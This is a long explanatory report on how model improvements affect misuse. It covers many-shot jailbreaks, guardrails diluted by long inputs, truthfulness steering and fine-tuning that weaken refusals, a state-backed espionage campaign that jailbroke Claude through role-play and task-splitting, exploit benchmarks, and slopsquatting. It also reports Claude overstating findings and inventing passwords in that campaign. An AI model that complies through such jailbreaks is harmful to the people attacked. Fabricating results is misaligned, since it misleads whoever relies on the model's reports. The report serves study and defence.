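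Recall may fall because the input is longer or because the harmless text obscures the harmful passage, which Chen and colleagues call dilution. Adding Wikipedia text increases both length and dilution, so they built a second set of inputs with no harmless text by repeating each harmful passage until it filled the required length. Recall fell by 18 points on these inputs (from 85.4% to 67.5%) and by 51 points when harmless text filled the space (from 76.0% to 25.1%). Length alone can therefore explain about a third of the loss, and dilution seems to cause most of the rest.

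Measurements inside six of the classifiers support this. A language model gives each token in its input a share of attention, which determines how much that token influences the result. The shares add up to 1, so longer inputs leave less for each part. The harmful passage's share in the longest inputs was between a third and a fifth of its share in the shortest.

Chen and colleagues also restricted the classifiers to part of each input. Average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2% when they processed only the harmful passage, but fell to 24.0% when they processed an equal amount of harmless text instead. Shortening an input therefore helps only if the harmful part is kept.

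The simplest fix is to cut the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece separately, and flag the whole input if any piece is unsafe. A harmful paragraph then makes up a large part of at least one piece. On the Wikipedia test, this raised the six classifiers' average score from 64.9 to 82.0 out of 100, on a measure that also penalizes false alarms.

False alarms are the obvious drawback, because a long document gives the classifier many chances to make one. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and a document of about 32,000 words contains 64 pieces. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

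1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the size of the pieces based on the input's length, and by leaving the input whole when cutting it did not help. The method still made PolyGuard slightly worse overall on long answers, and it requires more computing. Another method, which needs less computing, increases the attention that certain parts of the classifier give to likely harmful passages. Its average gain was 13 points, compared with 22 for checking pieces.

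Checking pieces worked especially well against many-shot jailbreaking. The six classifiers flagged an average of 73.6% of 320 attack prompts when given each prompt whole, and 100% when given it in pieces. This is as expected, since nearly every piece of such a prompt contains a harmful example. However, the test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary users the method would block. Checking pieces should also work less well when the harm only becomes clear from combining several innocent-looking passages.

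Without the repair, longer prompts make the chat model more likely to comply, as Anthropic's curve shows, and the guardrail less likely to detect the attack. The six classifiers' average detection rate for many-shot prompts fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts became 16 times longer. The attack also worked on one of the classifiers, YuFeng-XGuard. In 88.1% of cases, the examples in the prompt led it to produce something other than a usable verdict.

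### Tests of current models

The many-shot experiments used chat models that are several generations old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of single harmful requests, harmful conversations over several turns, and prompt injection. Its table of contents lists long context only among the model's capabilities, and no heading mentions many-shot jailbreaking or any other attack that depends on length. Anthropic may have included these attacks under a broader heading, such as robustness testing for cybersecurity.

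Mythos 5.1 handled harmful multi-turn conversations about as well as its predecessor. This is only indirect evidence about many-shot attacks, because a many-shot attacker writes the assistant's replies in advance, whereas in a real conversation the model writes its own and can refuse early. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Recognizing such risks should help with long inputs, although the broader context can also be short.

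Hadeliya and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast's competence collapsed along with its refusals, which provided accidental protection against misuse. Newer models may lack that protection. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks. If such a model refused less as its input grew, it could probably still finish a harmful task.

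## Editing a model to hallucinate less

Changing a model's internal workings to make it more truthful can also weaken its refusals. In the most direct test of this, *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) applied hallucination-reducing methods to Llama-3-8B and measured how often it then answered harmful requests.

Mahmoud and colleagues use "hallucination" for cases in which a model gives a false answer although it has access to the right facts. They measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person. (There is no need to wait.)

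The methods act on the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains a number of attention heads. An attention head is a small component that picks out which earlier words matter at a given point and passes on information from them. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads. Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes, without retraining it:

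*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the text at one point inside the model, *v* is a direction, such as "toward true answers", and *α* sets how far the developer moves *h* in that direction.

### Two truthfulness methods and their side effect

Mahmoud and colleagues began with two published methods. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) strengthens attention heads whose activity is linked to true answers. TruthX uses a small additional network to find a truthful direction and shifts the model's internal representations along it. Both methods raised Llama-3-8B's score on TruthfulQA but also made it answer more of the harmful requests in two standard sets, AdvBench and StrongReject.

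With ITI, three older Llama 2 models also gave unsafe answers to between 9% and 26% of AdvBench requests. The largest model (70 billion parameters) did worse on AdvBench than the 13-billion-parameter one, so larger models were not reliably safer. The paper doesn't report these models' rates without ITI, so the size of the increase is unclear.

### The price of each added point

Mahmoud and colleagues then built their own direction so that they could vary how strongly they steered the model. They trained a small add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which produced a direction toward falsehood, and steered Llama-3-8B in the opposite direction.

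| Steering strength | Correct on TruthfulQA | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Between strengths 0 and 2, each added point of accuracy came with about 1.2 points of attack success on AdvBench:

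(2.2 − 0.8) ÷ (15.6 − 14.4) = 1.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.2

Between strengths 2 and 5, the price was almost six times as high:

(74.8 − 2.2) ÷ (26.1 − 15.6) = 72.6 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 6.9

Attack success rose fastest relative to accuracy between strengths 3 and 4, by nearly 15 points for each point of accuracy gained. That ratio then fell to about 2, probably because the model was already answering most of the harmful requests.

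Steering that was weak enough to leave most refusals intact did little to improve the TruthfulQA score. The benchmark has only 817 questions, so a gain of 1.2 points is at most ten more correct answers, and the mildest steering lowered the score. Nearly all of the improvement came at strengths where refusals were falling sharply, and even then the model got about three quarters of the questions wrong.

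Some of the answers counted as successful attacks are harmless. Mahmoud and colleagues' examples include malware and a phishing script, but also a fire-starting tutorial that gives ordinary campfire advice. The rise in attack success from 0.8% to 74.8% is still far too large for harmless answers alone to explain.

The paper's illustration of the trade-off also raises doubts about how truthful the "truth-seeking" model is. A normal model refuses a question about race and crime, while the "truth-seeking" one answers with crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, which strongly suggests that the model made them up. A model can score higher on a test of common misconceptions and still invent statistics.

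### Heads that carry both signals

Mahmoud and colleagues think truthfulness and refusals interfere with each other because some attention heads carry signals for both. To find heads that contribute to false answers, they switched off one head at a time and measured how much less likely the model became to give a known wrong answer and a known right one:

influence = drop for the wrong answer − drop for the right answer

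A positive result means the head supports the wrong answer. A similar comparison between refusals and harmful replies identified heads that support refusing. The two groups overlapped noticeably, and steering toward truth weakened both.

Interfering with the 20 heads that overlapped most also raised attack success. This confirms that those heads matter for refusals, but it doesn't show that truthfulness steering works through them. The overlap may look larger than it is, because Mahmoud and colleagues found the refusal heads using 157 harmful requests that the steered model had already answered.

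A simpler explanation is that any strong push can disturb refusals, even one unrelated to truth. Some of the steered model's replies to harmful requests began with mangled words such as "I'm't" and "I'm'd", so the steering seems to have damaged the first few words, where a refusal normally begins. Mahmoud and colleagues report no comparison with an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested a direction unrelated to truth by steering models toward JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. In Llama-2-7B, the share of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0% to 11.5%. Steering changed the models' likely output most in the first few tokens. Starting with a JSON bracket keeps a reply from opening with "Sorry", and a model tends to continue as it began.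 Shared attention heads may still add to the effect of truthfulness steering, but refusals can weaken without them.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues extend their explanation to fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken refusals. According to Xiong and colleagues, Xiangyu Qi's team found in 2023 that even commonly used, harmless training data could have this effect.

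Fine-tuning on harmless data still weakens refusals in newer models, but the effect depends heavily on the data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It gave a plan after training on 1,600 examples of everyday instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on math problems.

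This pattern held for most of the models. Training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on math or medical questions rarely did. The exception was OLMo-2-13B. After it was trained on math, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 23 to 35 percentage points.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifier separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 versions. Just before the reply began, the gap between them had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The versions with weakened refusals still encoded whether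 a request was harmful, but less of that information reached the point where the reply starts.

These results fit only part of Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Shared heads could be one place where the signal gets lost. But if learning to avoid wrong answers were enough to weaken refusals, training on math and medicine should have done so more often. The kind of training data seems to matter more, perhaps because training on general instructions teaches a model to do whatever the user asks.

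*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several other causes that researchers have proposed, including a few unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings. The paper itself proposes that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal, which is close to what Cao and colleagues observed.

### Protecting refusals during training

Whatever the cause, a developer may be able to protect refusals directly. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates the mixed signals in a model's heads into simpler ones called features. They identified features linked to refusing but not to false answers. At every training step, they then removed the part of the update that would have changed those features:

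new update = planned update − the part that affects refusal features

They tested this on Llama-3-8B with a set of harmless common-sense questions. LoRA, in the table below, is a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged.

| Version | Average score on seven ordinary tasks | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
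|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| LoRA with refusals protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Mahmoud and colleagues report an average of 56.15% for plain fine-tuning, but the seven scores behind it average 68.7%. The protected version therefore beat plain fine-tuning by about 6 points, not the 19 they report. LoRA is the fairer comparison because the protected version also uses it. Protecting refusals lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points and removed most of the remaining unsafe answers.

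The benefit was much larger when a tenth of the training data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Attack success on AdvBench was then 55.2% with LoRA and 4.0% with protection. Protecting randomly chosen features reduced attack success only to 40.0%, so the choice of features mattered.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the repair on fine-tuning, not on steering, so the original problem remains unresolved. The protected model's TruthfulQA score rose only from 34.8% to 36.5%, under a multiple-choice scoring rule that gives higher numbers than the one used in the steering test. Nobody has shown that the repair would preserve refusals if truthfulness improved by a large amount.

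### How far the trade-off reaches

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods on three small models and found a much smaller side effect. Steering against hallucination typically changed the rate of harmful answers by only 0.8 percentage points. Their main test excluded settings that changed the models' replies to ordinary requests too much, which probably ruled out steering as strongly as Mahmoud and colleagues did at their highest setting. When Siu, Crispino and colleagues replaced this limit with a rule that steered only on certain prompts, one kind of hallucination steering left Llama-3.1-8B "partially jailbroken".

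This fits the table of steering strengths, where gentle steering did little damage. But a method that barely changes a model has few side effects, and gentle steering often had little benefit. In two of Siu and colleagues' three models, it hardly reduced claims with no support in either the input or the training data, one of the two kinds of hallucination they tested.

The evidence for a steep trade-off therefore comes from small open models, a test of common misconceptions, and internal edits that commercial chatbots may not use. A company that wants fewer false statements has other options, the simplest being to tell the model not to make things up.

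That instruction can also have the opposite side effect of making a model too cautious. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in Balzac's novels and questioned four models about them, with and without an instruction that included the words "Don't make it up". Some questions had no answer in the text, so the right response was to say so.

| Model | Found the stated fact, without → with instruction | Avoided inventing an answer, without → with instruction |
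|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 86.7% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 83.2% → 82.4% |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax", but only ChatGPT-5-mini lost many. When its context window was full, its score for finding facts fell from 89% to 72%. DeepSeek-V3.2 invented fewer answers and lost almost no correct ones, and the instruction hardly affected the other two models.

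This doesn't contradict Mahmoud and colleagues, because the questions were about a story and included no harmful requests. But it shows that a model can hallucinate less either by giving more correct answers or by declining more often when it doesn't have the answer. An instruction that encourages declining seems less likely to weaken refusals than a push toward answering, though Ebrahimzadeh and Salili did not test that.

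Declining more often can make a model less helpful, but not necessarily by much. *Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, a paper from the same 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that truthfulness and helpfulness conflict in only a small subset of training examples. Safety measures can also improve accuracy. In tests of a model that takes pictures and text, *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025) found that two defenses against jailbreaks raised the share of correct answers by 12.8 and 10.6 percentage points.

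The trade-off can also be avoided in finished products. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and is also more robust to misuse. In tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, it refused malicious requests much more reliably, though it also refused more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 was slightly easier to misuse through harmful developer instructions and through "prefill", in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's reply. Prefill can weaken refusals because they depend heavily on the first few words of the reply.

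This is not a matched comparison, so it can't isolate how reducing hallucination affected refusals. Anthropic could have lost some safety through one change and regained it through another. The steering experiments, by contrast, edited a model after its safety training and did nothing to restore its refusals. New models also don't always hallucinate less. On factual questions without outside sources, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

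## Fewer errors in the hands of attackers

The edits that made Llama-3-8B more truthful also weakened its refusals, but a more accurate model can help an attacker even if its refusals don't change. A model's mistakes slow an attacker as they do anyone else. A thief who gets an invented password from a model wastes time trying to log in, much as a programmer wastes time on an invented command. When a developer reduces such mistakes, everyone who can get the model's help benefits, including people who get it by lying about their purpose.

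### How errors add up

Accuracy matters most in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 12% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 82% of the time:

0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

Raising per-step reliability from 90% to 99% makes success at the whole task almost seven times as likely, even though the gain looks modest in a test of single steps.

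The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody can retry a failed one. Real attacks often violate both assumptions. A model that misunderstands a network at the start will probably make several related mistakes, so its failures will cluster in some attempts and leave others free of errors. With the same average accuracy, it would then finish more than 12% of its attempts.

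Retries can make an even bigger difference. If the attacker notices every failure and can retry each step once, the weaker model gets each step right 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time, the same as the stronger model without retries. An error that the attacker can spot and correct only delays the attack, so errors protect victims best when they are hard to notice or when a single one sets off an alarm that ends the attack.

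### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to spy on other organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers were using Claude Code themselves, so they did not need the flaws that let outsiders hijack it.

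The group told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude searched the victims' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords, and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in through it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

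Claude's mistakes made it less useful to the group. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check all of its results carefully, and Anthropic wrote that this "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks."

Some of these mistakes probably hindered attackers much more than others did. A false password is easy to catch because the login fails. It takes longer to find out that a supposedly secret document is already public, since someone has to look for it.

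The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of the share of the work that Claude did, not of its success rate. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some cybersecurity critics were skeptical of the company's account.

### Attackers who check the model's work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the 2025 group's approach had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some attackers used software that anyone can download.

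Several of these attackers had also automated the checking. One Russian-speaking criminal had agents retest each finding and keep it only if it gave working access. A group in China had agents run attack code against the group's own copies of security products and revise it until it worked. A French-speaking activist used agents to vet findings from different AI models. These attackers had added retries to the process, as in the 20-step example, so many of the model's errors now take up some computing time instead of a person's attention.

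The activist, working alone, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used agents for nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let a program act as a signed-in user. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show what a typical attacker achieves.

These cases suggest that errors hinder attackers less than they did in 2025, but it's unclear how much of the change comes from more accurate models, because the attackers also had better software around their newer models. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

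In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

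Better detection may explain part of that rise, and the score does not measure the model's accuracy. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, a stage where an agent has to adapt to a live system. Unreliable models might partly explain the low figure, but many attackers may never have reached that stage.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

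On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to a limited number of partners that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it made this decision largely because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities, did not require the restriction.

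An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run an attacker's code on someone else's computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compared the new model with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

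Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model much better at repairing flaws. A developer who wants to help honest programmers would aim for the same improvements. Mythos Preview is a clear example of an upgrade that makes a model's help more valuable to an attacker, however often the model refuses.

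*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two tests that Anthropic developed or ran with university researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and has up to 300 turns to write an exploit, which software then scores. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run code of its choice in V8. No other model did this with any of the flaws in the same set-up, although one did it with two flaws when it had its own specialized software.

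The other test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each with a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview completed 157 using the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 completed 15. The main version of the test runs without some of the defenses an attacker would normally face, and Mythos Preview still failed more than four fifths of the tasks.

Exploits themselves also vary in reliability. Previously published exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues point out that reliability often matters in practice because an attacker may get only one attempt.

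A model's false claims hinder this kind of work less because software can catch many of them. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects when a program misuses its memory. If the flaw a model reports isn't real, the tool detects nothing. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 found, and all 112 were real. A spy has no comparable tool to tell whether a stolen document is valuable. Errors are therefore likely to stop hindering attackers sooner in tasks that a computer can check.

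Failed attempts were also cheap. Carlini and colleagues ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a computer remotely, along with several dozen other findings. At that price, an attacker could afford to use a model that fails most of the time.

The public got a model of this class about two months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covers the June 9 launch of one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has "relevant safeguards lifted" and is only for a few trusted partners. Anthropic later said their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released.

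Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reported in September 2026. Those attackers used its less capable models, so their operations don't show what someone could do with an unrestricted Mythos.

### The jailbreak tax

An attacker who uses a jailbreak may get a worse answer than an honest user would. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Instructions for making a weapon are hard to grade, so they used questions with known answers. They taught models to refuse ordinary math or biology questions, then jailbroke the models and checked whether their answers were right. They also reworded math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them without any extra training.

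The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

Refusals do not count toward the jailbroken model's accuracy, so the jailbreak tax measures how good the answers are, not how often the jailbreak works.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school math problems. One jailbreak, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking barely reduced the model's accuracy, although it often failed to get an answer at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost as much as 26% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Under most jailbreaks, the largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones, so it seemed that better models would not eliminate the loss.

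The jailbreak tax was much smaller in newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to think. On all five sets of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker using the newer model would still have had better help than an honest user of the older one.

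Many of the jailbreaks encoded the request, and Haiku 4.5 often failed because it could not decode the question, whereas the stronger models could. Jailbreaks that relied on role-play or false instructions generally reduced the stronger models' accuracy by less than 10%. This is a problem for defenders because the spies in the 2025 campaign also used role-play.

The two studies conflict less than their results suggest. None of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks needed another model to rewrite the request, the method that had reduced Llama's accuracy the most. That method could still reduce accuracy substantially in newer models. Most of the 28 also failed to get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but the most effective one got past them in at least 92% of tests, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under it.

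Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks did more damage to reasoning than to recall. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of an agent, it was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6. They suggest that small errors may compound over many steps, although they did not test this. The 20-step example shows how it could happen. If a jailbreak lowered the success rate of each step by just 2.5%, the chance of finishing the whole task would fall by about 40%:

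1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

A jailbreak may make a model noticeably worse at long tasks, even when it barely affects the model's answers to single questions. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this "jailbreak tax" when arguing that a model is safe.

### A trial with novices in biology

A model's test scores don't show how much it helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) measured this by comparing novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

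The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even the low end of that range is a large uplift. Experts had done four of the eight sets with only the internet, and the novices with models beat them on three.

However, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices apparently didn't get all the help the models could give, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers. If so, a more accurate model might help a novice less than would be expected from its own scores, at least until people learn to use it well.

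The trial measured the effect of having a model at all, not of upgrading one. It also can't show whether the novices could have done the same work in a laboratory, which requires practical skills as well as correct answers. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was more capable than its earlier models in this area, but that its safeguards kept the risk of a catastrophe from known types of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

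### What defenders gain

Defenders benefit from accuracy too, since they have to check a model's findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested how well 24 combinations of models and supporting software found undisclosed flaws in a real program. They note that experts generally have to verify each reported flaw, so the rate of false reports largely determines how much human work a model creates. The most capable models made few false reports. But some others performed about as well at a tenth of the cost, so an attacker may not need the best model to find flaws.

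The models also found different flaws. The study confirmed 265 in total, and the best combination found only 60.4% of them in two runs. A company that checks its software with one model could easily miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare these models to fuzzers, programs that search for flaws in software by feeding it random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an important part of how programmers keep software secure. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release such models carelessly.

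Finding a flaw protects people only after someone writes a patch and users install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) says that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. The patch also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is.

A capable model can use that information quickly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos on 21 publicly known flaws in the core of Windows. The model first demonstrated an attack within 31 minutes and crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws. It also wrote eight full exploits, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours. An attacker with such a model would have plenty of time to target a company that waits a week to install updates.

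Finding more flaws can also lead to more attacks, even if attackers exploit the same share of them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI helps people find 100,000 flaws in a year, up from 50,000 the year before. If attackers exploit 1.4% of the flaws each year, the number exploited rises from 700 to 1,400.

If attackers exploit the same share of flaws while the total doubles, the number they exploit would also double, from 700 in the first year to 1,400 in the second.

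The share of flaws that attackers exploit would fall if AI mainly found obscure flaws that no attacker would bother with. Programmers could also use the extra reports to fix old flaws, like the one in OpenBSD, before an attacker found them.

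## Upgrades that made misuse harder

A model's mistakes can slow an attacker down, but some attacks work only because models make mistakes, so a more accurate model leaves less to exploit. Other upgrades make a model more likely to recognize harm. Leaving out these cases would make upgrades look more dangerous than they are.

### Software packages that don't exist

When a model writes code, it often relies on packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Sometimes it names a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation just fails. But anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the names it invents, and publish malware under one of them. The next programmer who gets that name from the model and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting",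 and it requires no jailbreak or hidden instructions.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models make this mistake. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against full lists of the packages on the two registries. Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI. The rates for those three ranged from 3.59% to 5.76%.

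An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model is likely to invent it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name recurred all ten times in 43% of cases and did not recur in 39%. An attacker could therefore repeat a prompt to find the names that the model invents consistently.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026:

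| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The big improvement is in open models. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the table, is well below the 2024 average of 21.7%, though it is far larger than the open models of that time. Small models still make the mistake often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an average rate of 29.7% in eight small open models across four programming languages. In each of three model families, the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

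GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.59% in 2024, so the best commercial models have hardly improved. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models which packages the code needed, whereas Churilov took the names from the code and its installation commands. Churilov also removed several kinds of false positive, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Before that correction, the five rates ranged from about 4.6% to 6.1%.

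The remaining errors may also be more useful to attackers. In 2024, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) also found that newer models mostly invented one-off names. But in a much larger sample, Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. An attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of four companies, although registry rules block some of these names.

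So far, few attackers seem to have taken advantage. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 (about 1%) had been registered about six months later, at least one with malware. Churilov's list of shared names had been public by accident for most of that time, with no detectable effect. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that a hacking campaign had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, under plausible names like those that AI invents. But only three of the 536 npm names in Churilov's data had new owners by November, so the campaign seems to have used few of them.

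Accuracy is a better defense here than a filter that checks whether a package exists before it is installed. The filter fails once an attacker registers a name the model made up, because the package then exists. A model that never suggests the name protects the programmer even then.

Retrieval can help models invent fewer package names. When Djire and colleagues gave their small models information about real packages, the average rate of invented names fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. The rate fell in Python, Ruby and Rust but rose in JavaScript, from 23.4% to 36.1%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the JavaScript index or the way they searched it.

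Fine-tuning worked better for Spracklen and colleagues, but it made a DeepSeek model much worse at programming. Training the model on answers that named only real packages cut its rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but also cut its score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### More time to reason

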